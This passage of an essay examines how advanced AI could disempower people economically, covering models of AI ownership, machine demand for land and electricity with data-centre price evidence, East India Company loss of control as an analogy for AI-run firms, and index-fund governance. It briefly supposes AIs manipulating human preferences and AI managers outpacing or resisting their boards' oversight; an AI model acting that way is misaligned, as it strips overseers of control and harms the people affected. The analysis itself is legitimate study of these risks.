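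Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same budget of agent currency. Personal agents would then bid for computing power and other shared resources on their users' behalf, ideally until no user preferred anyone else's purchases to their own. The users would remain the consumers. The researchers acknowledge that better agents would still get more for the same budget.

### Changing the numbers or the structure

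The models differ a good deal in what they let an AI do.

| Model | Who owns | Who saves | Who consumes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | People and machines own their labour; either can own land | Either, by adding to its own numbers | Both absorb resources | They disappear if machines get all the land |
| Hanson | People own capital; emulations may own themselves | People and emulations | Both | They earn no wages and live on investments |
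| Ely and Szentes | People | Nobody; machines copy themselves | Only people | They own everything and consume nothing |
| Lo and Zhao | Left out | Left out; AIs copy themselves | Left out; AIs use resources to copy themselves or help people | They grow or decline, depending on how helpful AIs stay |
| Growiec and colleagues | People and AIs | Both | Left open | Their share shrinks towards nothing |
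| *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* | Each holds money | Nobody | Both | They trade with each other and ignore the AI |
| Regmi and colleagues | AI agents | AI agents | AI agents, very little | The town has no human residents |

Kulveit complained in February 2026 that economists change the numbers in their models but not the structure. He argues that the difficult part of economics is deciding which few features of the world to keep, and that the mathematics that follows is usually correct but settles little. He wants anyone who models advanced AI to say whether AIs are agents, whether they own capital, how they consume and what kind of government the model assumes, which the models he criticizes don't do.

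One of Kulveit's examples is the claim that people will keep a comparative advantage in some work. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a lawyer pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes because an hour of her own time is worth more. If she could start another copy of herself for $10, she would have the copy do them instead. Kulveit also doubts that human preferences would stay fixed. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, and much more capable AIs might do the same to adults. Household spending could then stay high while sellers decided what people wanted.

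He adds that if an analysis relies on ten unstated assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that a single mistake ruins the conclusion, which is too harsh a standard for many models.

Economists who replied to Kulveit online mostly agreed. One said that publishing work on transformative AI is a nightmare because reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups. Kulveit names Korinek as somebody who avoids the mistake. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, Korinek (2018) found that several kinds of agent fit "easily into our frameworks", which suggests that economists have the tools but rarely use them. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) was still telling colleagues that they had "barely begun thinking" about AI as a delegated agent or an autonomous actor.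 That is starting to change, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys the open questions for an economics handbook.

The most pointed reply asked for an example of a conclusion that fails once AIs can consume. The commenter was right that forecasts of very fast growth or a vanishing labour share don't seem to fail. But Trammell and Patel also conclude that whoever owns the capital will be rich, and in Ely and Szentes's model, owning capital doesn't guarantee this. Ely and Szentes's result rests on some fragile assumptions, but no change to the saving rates or returns in Trammell and Patel's account could have produced it.

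## Whether machine demand for energy, chips and land leaves people with less

People whose share of the economy shrinks can still get richer, as they do for a long time in the 115-year example. Whether they do depends largely on what they want to buy. If demand for bicycles rises, factories make more of them, and the price ends up close to the cost of making one. But hardly any farmland can be added, so rising demand pushes up its price until some buyers, usually the poorest, drop out.

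Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute one good at a time. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems can use a resource more efficiently than people can, there will be economic pressure to take it out of human use.

### Ten times the goods, a hundredth of the land

Suppose people own everything at first, and every owner spends 5% of their income on the use of land and the rest on manufactured goods. The economy then grows a thousandfold, while the human share of wealth and income falls from 100% to 1% because other owners reinvest more. People's total income is now ten times what it was. Factories make a thousand times as many goods, so the price of goods hasn't changed, and people can buy ten times as many.

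The amount of land hasn't changed either, but owners spend a thousand times as much on it, so rents are a thousand times higher. People have ten times as much to spend on land, but they can rent only one hundredth as much of it as before.

If all owners divide their spending in the same way, the amount of any good that people end up with, compared with before, is

*h* × *G*

where *h* is the human share of income and *G* is how many times larger the supply has become. When *h* is 1%, supply has to grow a hundredfold for people just to keep what they had.

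| Good | Growth in supply | What people have, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 1,000-fold | 10 times as much |
| Energy, if supply keeps up with the economy | 1,000-fold | 10 times as much |
| Energy, if supply grows more slowly | 100-fold | The same amount |
| Energy, if supply grows very slowly | 10-fold | A tenth |
| Land | None | A hundredth |

Even if people stopped buying goods and spent their whole income on renting land, they would get only about 17% of it, because the 5% that the other owners spend on land is nearly five times people's total income. Today's farmland feeds about eight billion people, so 17% of it would feed roughly 1.4 billion at today's yields.

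Plenty of energy would make this problem much less serious. People with ten times as much electricity could grow food indoors under lamps and take the salt out of seawater. But producing energy also takes land. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Generating a hundred times as much with solar panels that convert a fifth of average sunlight would take about 9 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the Sahara, or 6% of all land. A thousand times as much would take about 60%, unless some of it came from nuclear power or from panels at sea or in space.

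### If people own the land

People end up much better off if they own all the land from the start and never sell it. Land earns 5% of all income, so their share can't fall to 1%. If they also own 1% of everything else, their income is nearly 60 times what it was. If they still spend 5% of that income on land, they rent out about 94% of the land, live on the remaining 6% and buy about 60 times as many goods as before.

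Landowners could even keep half the land for themselves without losing any rent. The other owners spend 5% of their income on whatever land is available, so they would pay as much for half of it as for 94%. But holding land back raises rents only if most landowners do it, and each would be tempted to rent out a little more.

Many people own no land. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income, the figure used in the example. They think this share may stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Landowners would then receive nearly all income, and anyone who had sold land early to buy company shares would probably regret it.

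### What data centres can test

Today's data centres are poor evidence of how self-owned firms would affect households, because they have human owners and mostly human users. A household that pays more for electricity may get some of that value back through dividends or useful software. Researchers can use data centres' effect on prices to study whether machine demand makes scarce goods more expensive for households, but not what would happen if the machines' owners weren't human.

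Data centres are hard to outbid for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt. The chip alone costs about 68 cents for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) it uses. If the price of power rises from 8 cents per kWh to 24, the data centre's combined cost for the chip and its power rises by about a fifth. The same 16-cent increase almost doubles the bill of a household paying 18 cents per kWh, so the household will cut back sooner.

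So far, data centres use little of the world's electricity. They consumed 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.7% of the total, and should use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity overall, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Enlit, an energy-industry publication, puts the rise for AI-focused data centres at 50%. Data centres of all kinds still accounted for only about a twelfth of the growth in world electricity use that year.

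### American electricity bills

Data centres are much more concentrated in the United States, where they used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024 and more than 20% of Virginia's, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Forecasts for 2030 put the national share at 9% to 17%.

Watten and colleagues nevertheless estimate that data centres slightly lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Much of a household's bill goes towards power lines and other fixed costs, which a new customer helps to pay. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1,000 and sells 10,000 kWh that cost 4 cents each to generate, so customers pay 14 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another 2,000 kWh. Even if this raises the cost of generation to 5 cents per kWh, everybody pays about 13.3 cents, because the fixed costs are spread over 12,000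 kWh.

Comparing states directly could mislead, since companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore use a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways and data centres follow the cables, so a state's planned mileage helps to predict how many data centres it has. They assume that, after adjusting for population and GDP, the plan is connected with electricity prices only through data centres.

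On this method, doubling data-centre capacity lowers household rates by 3.5%, or about half that if the estimate covers only 2019 to 2024. Comparisons of the same states over time that don't use the highways show almost no effect. So it is safer to conclude that data centres hadn't raised rates by 2024 than that they had lowered them. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, but they also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the result.

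Something like this may have happened in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people from Illinois to New Jersey. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, and it has been at least $325 in the three auctions since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17–20% in 2025. In Illinois, the part of the bill that pays for electricity itself is 29–50% higher than two years ago, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), published by a consumer group.

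PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the charges from the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres, BTW Media reports. That is about $110 a year for each resident of the region, although businesses pay much of it. These figures probably overstate what customers pay. According to Power Magazine, PJM has pointed out that power utilities generate themselves or buy under contract isn't exposed to the auction price.

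Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* puts the share at 49% in the first three of those auctions. It fell to 38% in the latest. Some of the data centres in these estimates don't exist yet. PJM buys capacity years ahead, based on forecasts, so households can end up paying for data centres that are never built.

Capacity is only one part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and data centres accounted for 9% of that total (Howland, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, 2026). Even if none of that 9% had existed a year earlier, it would explain less than a third of the increase. The war in the Middle East has also raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA.

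Some analysts blame PJM itself. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in PJM's model of its own grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the AI industry. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to a surge in data-centre demand and supply-chain problems. These explanations overlap, so the same dollar can be attributed to more than one cause. Data centres would have cost households less if companies could have built power plants quickly, and a bad auction would have done less harm if demand hadn't been rising.

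### A Texas forecast

Estimates for the next few years come only from models. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) assume that 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas are all running by 2030. Under that assumption, households pay an extra 1.64 cents per kWh in the summer months, or about $25 a month for a home that uses 1,500 kWh.

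About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new power lines. If companies can build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents, or about $14 a month for the same home. Building a quarter of the announced projects instead of all of them would cut the wholesale part of the increase by only about 40%, from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents.

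*AI for AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Wholesale prices rise from $30 to about $46 to $49 per megawatt-hour over six years, an increase of 1.6 to 1.9 cents per kWh, even though investors build new plants at the best possible pace. Without new plants, prices roughly double within a decade. *AI for AI* also argues against relying on Watten and colleagues' result, because demand was growing slowly in the years they studied and the grid had spare capacity.

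These are noticeable increases, but most families that can afford their electricity now could still afford it with another $25 on a summer bill. The increases are far smaller than the thousandfold rise in the land example.

### Chips, water and land

Companies can make more chips, unlike land, but a new factory takes years to build. Until then, AI companies and the makers of phones and laptops compete for the same supply. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main makers of memory chips, announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers. It cited demand from AI data centres and said the change would help it supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

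The memory used alongside AI chips needs roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. When a factory switches some production to it, makers of consumer devices therefore lose about three times as much memory as AI companies gain. Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025, but some of the rise was a recovery from unusually low prices after a glut, which had led manufacturers to cut production in 2023, so AI's share of the rise is hard to determine. Earlier shortages ended when new capacity opened, as the bicycle comparison predicts.

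The evidence on water and land consists mostly of disputes over individual sites. Sherman says Illinois residents have packed meetings to raise concerns about noise and water depletion. According to Watten and colleagues, state legislators have introduced bans on new data centres, many towns have imposed moratoriums, and about 70% of Americans oppose having one nearby. These objections don't show that people pay more for water or land because of data centres. Water prices might not reveal a shortage anyway, because American utilities generally set them to cover costs. When water runs short, households are therefore more likely to face restrictions than to be outbid for it.

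Land in general is still cheap. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Data centres need sites with power lines and fibre-optic cables, so they may well raise land prices in a few places. But Trammell and Patel see few signs that the owners of natural resources are receiving a growing share of world income, as we would expect if machines were already outbidding people for those resources in general.

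### Making more and using less

In August 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed an extra auction to pay for new supply to meet a shortage of power, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). PJM expects that data centres could add 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038, compared with a summer peak of 156 gigawatts for its whole region in 2026.

High prices haven't yet brought in enough capacity. In the auction for 2027–28, PJM sought 20% more capacity than it expected to need at the peak but got only 14.4% more. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and an auction that guarantees a price for only one year, when a developer needs many years to recover the cost of a plant. Energy supply is therefore hard to expand in the short run, like land, but can grow in the long run, more like the supply of bicycles, if governments and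 manufacturers let companies build.

Efficiency is less reliable protection. Enlit reports that the power needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the kind of task stayed the same, they did about fifteen times as many. Efficiency also raises the price a data centre can afford to pay for electricity. If a firm can earn ten times as much from each kilowatt-hour, it can outbid a household that needs it for heating. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure. Efficiency helps people more directly when it reduces their own energy needs, for example through better insulation.

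### Refusing the highest bid

A government can also refuse to let some things go to the highest bidder, as zoning does with land. A town that bans data centres keeps its fields whatever a developer offers, but Sherman points out that the ban doesn't protect the town's electricity bills, because capacity auctions cover many states at once.

Rules for the whole grid could protect people. Under a plan that PJM sent to federal regulators in August 2026, new data centres and other customers of at least 50 megawatts would have to arrange their own supply or be the first to lose power when the grid is under stress. Customers who don't bring their own supply would also drop out of the capacity auction, so they would no longer push up its price (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). The rule on power cuts would start in June 2027, but it needs help from the states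 to work. Consumer advocates and the market monitor wanted action sooner, so in November they asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

PJM has also capped the auction price. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive. But a cap doesn't produce any electricity, and it may discourage companies from building power plants.

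In the land example, even a generous income might not be enough. Suppose a government taxes away all the rent on land, which is the most a land tax could raise, as Trammell and Patel note. It collects 5% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold, so it can pay people fifty times their original income. But renting as much land as before would cost them all of it, because land used to take 5% of their income and rents have risen a thousandfold. Their bids would raise rents further. Reserving farmland and homes for people would protect them more directly than giving them money to compete for land.

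A right to a fixed number of kilowatt-hours would protect people from higher electricity prices better than a fixed dollar payment, which buys less as prices rise. Guaranteeing 1,000 kWh a year to each of eight billion people would take 28% of the electricity the world used in 2025, but less than 3% if supply grew tenfold. A richer economy could easily provide this, but people would need to keep enough political power to insist on it.

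## Chartered companies that their owners and states lost control of

A government can reserve land or electricity for people only if the companies that want those resources obey it. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, and the Dutch East India Company, chartered in 1602, once made such obedience doubtful. Each held its country's monopoly on trade with Asia, kept its own soldiers and fought wars. By 1765 the English company was collecting taxes from more than 20 million people in India.

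People made every decision in the Dutch and English East India Companies, but those who were supposed to control the companies still lost control. The Dutch company's shareholders lost it to their directors, the English company's directors in London lost it to employees in Asia, and for some years the British state had little control over what the English company did in Bengal.

### Shareholders who could sell but not vote

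At first, Dutch merchants paid for voyages to Asia one at a time. When the ships came home, the directors sold the cargo, showed their accounts and paid the investors, so a director who cheated would have had trouble raising money for the next voyage. In 1602 the Estates General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged the rival firms into a single company. Its charter opens by crediting trade with the country's prosperity (*A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009).

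Under the Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter, shareholders had no meeting or vote, and they had to wait until 1612 for full accounts and the right to withdraw their money. Only six of the charter's 46 articles dealt with shareholders, while 22 dealt with directors, according to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010). Directors of the firms that merged to form the company had helped write the charter. The company's directors sat for life, and city governments filled vacancies. In Amsterdam, two or three of the four mayors were usually directors.

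The Estates General wanted the Dutch East India Company to fight Spain and Portugal, so the company spent heavily on war and at first paid no dividends. Its shares fell from 140% of their face value in 1605 to 80% in 1606.

Isaac Le Maire, a merchant who had invested 85,000 guilders in the Dutch East India Company, left its board in 1605. Gelderblom and colleagues think he had probably lost hope in the company's prospects. De Jongh (2010), in *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622–1625*, writes that he was forced out, presumably on suspicion of fraud. In 1609 Le Maire complained to the country's most senior official that debts were consuming the profits, that the board took no advice, and that the directors were enriching themselves while trying to avoid the accounts due in 1612.

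Le Maire wanted to break the company's monopoly and had held secret talks with the French king about a rival. He and his partners were also betting that the company's shares would fall. But his complaint about the accounts was right. In 1613 the Estates General made the company's capital permanent by letting the directors skip the accounts that the charter required, because it feared that withdrawals would weaken the company.

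Permanent capital lets a company build a fort or a chip factory, which it could not do with money that investors may reclaim at any moment. But it also took away the shareholders' power to withdraw their money, which was their best means of disciplining the directors. A shareholder who sold out left the buyer with the same problem, and the capital stayed under the directors' control.

When the company failed to publish its next accounts ten years later, investors who held almost 40% of the capital began a pamphlet campaign, which de Jongh describes. They also discouraged people from investing in the new Dutch West India Company, which gave them some leverage because the government badly wanted it to succeed. A revised charter in 1623 let large shareholders help nominate directors, created a committee of nine to supervise the board and allowed auditors to inspect the books.

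The directors got around most of this. In Amsterdam they refused to publish a list of the large shareholders and invited only friendly ones to choose members of the committee. In 1624 they removed the books and declared the matter closed. Six of the seven provinces wanted to give the committee real votes, but Holland, where many directors held public office, blocked the change. The Estates General stopped pressing the directors in 1625, when it needed the company's help in disputes with England and France.

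De Jongh thinks the protests died down mainly because business improved. In the early 1620s the company conquered the Banda Islands, the source of the world's nutmeg, and killed or drove out most of the inhabitants. Dividends then became plentiful, and the shareholders were satisfied even though they didn't control the company. The Bandanese owned no shares, so they received none of the dividends.

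### Dividends on borrowed money

Shareholders in an AI-run firm could easily check that a dividend had arrived, but the later history of the Dutch company suggests that this is a weak check. The figures below, in millions of guilders, come from the encyclopedia article *The East Indies*.

| Decade | Sales | Spending | Left over, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1640–1650 | 78.4 | 42.7 | 46% |
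| 1690–1700 | 127.2 | 106.9 | 16% |
| 1720–1730 | 185.6 | 172.9 | 7% |
| 1750–1760 | 188.0 | 184.9 | 2% |
| 1770–1780 | 199.6 | 186.5 | 7% |

Sales more than doubled while the margin almost disappeared. Unless the spending figures already include dividends, the surplus in the 1750s was enough to pay about 5% a year on the original capital of 6.4 million guilders. Global Financial Data's *The First and the Greatest* reports that the company paid high dividends, sometimes with borrowed money, which left less capital to reinvest. Shareholders had no published accounts, so they could easily assume that a dividend paid with borrowed money came from profit.

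The Dutch East India Company declined slowly. A lecture published by the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre (2026) recounts that some have dated the turning point to 1696, and that a director, Cornelis van der Oudermeulen, was analysing the decline in 1780. War with Britain broke out that year, and a history on Project Gutenberg Australia reports that business historians consider defeat in that war the main reason for the company's fall. Debt could also have contributed, because a company with thin margins has little money to get through a war. The company went bankrupt in 1795, after almost two centuries in which its shareholders never won effective control.

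### Six months from London

Unlike Dutch shareholders, English shareholders could vote. They met, elected directors every year and could dismiss them. But the directors had great difficulty controlling their own employees.

A ship took six to eight months to reach Asia, so London needed more than a year to hear of a problem and send an answer. Captains used the time to trade for themselves between Asian ports. According to the sociologist Emily Erikson, quoted in Columbia Magazine, they were doing so by 1620, and the company dismissed and fined those it caught. It also demanded oaths and bonds. In 1680 the company stopped its own trade between Asian ports and allowed officers some cargo space for their own goods, which gave captains another reason to stay in Asia longer.

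Captains didn't record their private trade in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, had to infer it from the ships' routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and sailed a loop of at least three ports. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27%) met both conditions.

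This measure is rough. Some of the 288 voyages may simply have been badly run, since inexperienced captains often missed the season for sailing home, and a quick private deal on a direct voyage wouldn't count at all. But private trade required local knowledge, so the measure is more believable because it includes 27 of the 41 voyages whose captains knew the most regions on their route.

The delays were expensive because the company leased its ships, and late fees may have come to as much as 36% of a season's profits. Yet Erikson and Bearman argue that the company gained in the long run because the captains connected markets that the directors had neglected. When they remove the private voyages from their map of the company's trade in 1712, 1720 or 1728, the network splits in two. Removing the same number of ordinary voyages to the same destinations does less damage. The Dutch, who tried to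 run everything through a headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, were slow to trade directly with China. The study measures only the connections between markets, though, and better connections may not have raised profits.

Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, goes further and finds that private trade, combined with the threat of dismissal, kept employees to their contracts, while salaries and bonds did little. Suppose an employee earned £30 a year in salary and £500 from private trade that depended on the company's ships and warehouses. Losing the job would cost him £530 a year, so he had a strong reason to do the company's work tolerably well. Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property relies on a similar incentive.

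The Dutch company later moved in the same direction. According to the historian Nierstrasz, as the company declined, it withdrew from some areas of business and gave its employees privileges there, which shifted the balance of power towards the employees.

### Bengal

An employee has less to fear from dismissal if he can make a fortune from a single act. In 1757 company troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey, and Clive put a new nawab on the throne. The directors had not ordered this and learned of it months later. Clive received about £234,000 from the new nawab, as much as the employee in the example would make from private trade in 468 years.

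Over the next eight years, company officials took more than £2 million in such presents. The directors ordered them to sign a promise to stop. The order reached Calcutta early in 1765, but senior officials left the promise unsigned and accepted presents from another nawab.

Later that year the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. Shareholders read such estimates and voted themselves higher dividends, and Parliament demanded £400,000 a year for the state. This gave both a reason to want the taxes to continue. The shareholders' meeting was also a poor check on employees. £500 of stock carried a vote, and men who had come home rich from Bengal could buy stock and divide it among their friends.

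The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who took charge there in 1772, told the East India Company's directors that at least a third of the population had died, though some later historians put the toll much lower. He also reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, so anyone in London who judged Bengal by its revenue would have thought it was doing well.

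This was absolute disempowerment. People starved while the company that governed them went on collecting their money, and they had neither shares nor votes.

The company's own finances failed next. Military costs had absorbed much of the expected surplus, officials in Bengal had written bills for London to pay, and unsold tea was piling up in its warehouses. When a bank failure set off a credit crisis in June 1772, the company couldn't borrow what it needed and asked the government for help.

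### How Parliament regained control

Parliament lent the company £1.4 million in 1773 and set conditions. Each later law took away more of its independence.

| Year | What Parliament did | What directors and shareholders kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Named a governor-general and made the directors show ministers their letters from India | Directors still gave orders; dividends could not exceed 6% until the company repaid the loan |
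| 1784 | Created a government board that could read and change orders to India | Directors still made most appointments; shareholders could no longer overturn decisions the board had approved |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | A monopoly on tea and on trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended the company's trading | Directors helped to govern India; shareholders got 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes |
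| 1858 | Transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown | Shareholders kept the dividend until 1874 |

After the East India Company was granted the right to collect Bengal's taxes, Parliament took 19 years to gain the power to overrule it and 93 years to end its rule. The company's directors took about a century to bring their captains under control. Erikson and Bearman attribute that partly to the resources the company gained after Plassey and partly to new competitors, who made private trade less profitable. The directors also reformed the sale of captaincies in the 1780s. Until then, shipowners could sell the post, and the company had little say in who got it.

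The British government regained control of the East India Company through the right to read its letters and change the answers. Parliament could also attach conditions whenever the company needed money or a new charter. Faster communication doesn't explain the recovery, because a letter to Calcutta still took about half a year in 1784, and Britain had no telegraph line to India until the 1860s.

Written rules were still easy to evade, even in England. The company had to pay extra fees for crews of more than 100 and carry a chaplain on ships of more than 500 tons, so its records are full of crews of 99 and ships of 499 tons. According to Choi's *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858*, historians disagree about how well the company and the government punished officials' misconduct after 1784.

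None of these laws gave the people of Bengal a vote. Control returned to the British state, which had its own interest in Indian revenue.

### From Calcutta to an AI manager

AI managers could make decisions so fast that their owners would fall behind, as London fell behind its officials in Calcutta because of distance. An official in Calcutta who made ten decisions a week would have made about 600 before anyone in London could object to the first. An AI manager that made ten decisions a second would make 600 in a minute. A board that read every report within an hour could be as many as 36,000 decisions behind.

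A board has two advantages over the directors in London. It can switch off an AI system at once, if the system allows it and the business can run without it. It could also keep a complete record of what the system did, whereas historians still have to guess which captains traded on the side. Neither advantage helps much if nobody has time to read the record.

The chartered companies are a weaker guide to what happens after owners and states lose control, because the money still went to people. Clive and his colleagues took it from Bengal and from the East India Company's shareholders, but they brought it back to Britain and spent it, partly on estates. A self-owned firm's profits would not reach people in this way.

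Because the employees wanted to retire in Britain, Parliament could also hold them to account, although it made limited use of this power. The House of Commons investigated Clive but declined to condemn him, and it prosecuted Hastings in a trial that began in 1788 and ended with his acquittal in 1795.

The British state had more control over the East India Company itself, because the company depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In 1772 lenders refused, and the directors turned to Parliament. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and Parliament abolished its rule the next year. An AI-run firm that used machines as guards and clerks would depend on fewer people. If it also reinvested its profits and never needed a loan, a government might wait a long time for an opportunity like the one in 1772.

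## What shareholders control when they do not manage

Shareholders in the English East India Company could vote for its directors, but most Americans who own shares through a pension or a fund never vote on company matters, and many couldn't name the companies they partly own. People who owned an economy managed by AI systems would be in a similar position, so the experience of today's savers is a partial test of whether ownership still pays without control.

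### Owners who stay away

In *Absentee Ownership* (1923), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that owners who took no part in a factory's work cared mainly about the income from it. He complained that they got too much of what they wanted, because managers acting for them would hold back output whenever scarcity raised profits, which harmed everyone else.

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, had nearly the opposite worry in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which held about half of all corporate wealth outside banking. They estimated that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because nobody else owned enough shares to challenge them. The telephone company AT&T had 567,694 shareholders, none of whom owned even 1% of it. The sociologist Maurice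 Zeitlin later objected that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the 200 companies and had presumed it for the rest of the 44%.

Small shareholders had little reason to resist. If an average AT&T shareholder had spent $100 on exposing $1 million of waste, her part of the savings would have been $1.76. Signing a proxy form was easier, and it let someone the managers had chosen vote on her behalf.

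Later writers answered that managers face other pressures. In 1965 the legal scholar Henry Manne described how takeovers could discipline them. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 each under good managers but trade at $70 under the current ones. A buyer can offer $85, replace the managers and make $15 a share. The old shareholders also gain $15 a share just by selling.

According to *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019), managers helped to bring about laws against hostile takeovers in a large majority of American states in the 1980s and 1990s. Today a hedge fund that thinks a company is badly run is more likely to buy a few percent of it and ask the other shareholders to elect new directors.

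Boards also pay managers partly in shares, so that managers gain when shareholders do. American shareholders can vote on this pay, but the vote doesn't bind the board, and they rejected just 2% of pay plans in the year to mid-2019, according to *The Goldilocks Dilemma* (Novick, 2020). Shareholders can sue directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense, but judges rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, even bad ones.

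### How an index fund votes

Suppose a nurse puts $10,000 into a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The fund uses her money to buy shares in all the companies, in proportion to their market value, so the fund is the shareholder and she owns units of the fund. A management firm such as Vanguard runs the fund, and its staff normally decide how to vote the shares. The nurse has a claim on the value of the shares and their dividends but no vote at the companies.

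An ordinary investor who dislikes a company's managers can sell, but an index fund has to keep its shares as long as the company stays in the index, so it can influence the company only through voting and private conversations.

Index funds now cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting*, a summary of research by three law professors. In 2025 these funds took in twice as much new money as funds whose managers pick shares, according to the same blog's *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026).

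BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, dominate the business. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) puts their combined holdings at roughly 20% of the American stock market. An analysis published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) puts their share of the S&P 500 at 15–16%, but finds that they are the top shareholders in over 75% of those companies.

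The Big Three's share of votes is larger than their share of stock because many other shareholders don't vote. If they hold 20% of a company and owners of only 80% of the shares vote, the Big Three cast 25% of the votes. Lucian Bebchuk gave 25% as their share of votes in the S&P 500 in Harvard Magazine's *Passive Corporate Governance* in 2020. He and Scott Hirst projected that it could reach 40% by 2040.

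### One working day a year

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that these firms have the power to oversee companies but little reason to spend money on it. In their example, a fund holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and better oversight would raise their value by 0.1%, or $1 million. The fund's savers would gain if that oversight cost less than $1 million. But the management firm charges an annual fee of only 0.1%, so it would earn an extra $1,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $10,000 today. A firm that cared only about its own profit would not spend $20,000 to make its savers $1 million richer.

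Bebchuk and Hirst also counted the staff who oversee companies and vote. The last column below divides their time equally among those companies, assuming 250 working days a year.

| Firm | Oversight staff | Companies held worldwide | Working days per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | 45 | about 11,200 | 1.0 |
| Vanguard | 21 | about 13,200 | 0.4 |
| State Street | 12 | about 12,200 | 0.25 |

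The firms presumably spend more time on their largest holdings than on the rest. Even if each employee cost $300,000, a generous estimate, none of the three spent more than 0.2% of the fees it earned from managing shares on this work. These figures date from 2019, and the firms had been expanding their teams.

More staff might not make the fund firms tougher on managers, because Bebchuk and Hirst think the firms have other reasons to go easy on them. Companies choose who runs their employees' pension plans, so a fund firm wants to be on good terms with executives in general. A fund firm that owns more than 5% of a company and tries to influence who controls it also has to file much more detailed reports, and BlackRock had stakes that large in 2,330 companies. Above all, fund firms that regularly forced out chief executives might provoke new laws against themselves, as corporate raiders did.

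Their voting is consistent with this. Goswami reports that in contested elections in 2025, Vanguard supported 8.6% of the candidates who challenged a company's own nominees, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. The ten largest fund managers also supported company managers more often than the next forty, according to the Harvard forum's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Neither result proves excessive deference, since some challengers may have been poor candidates.

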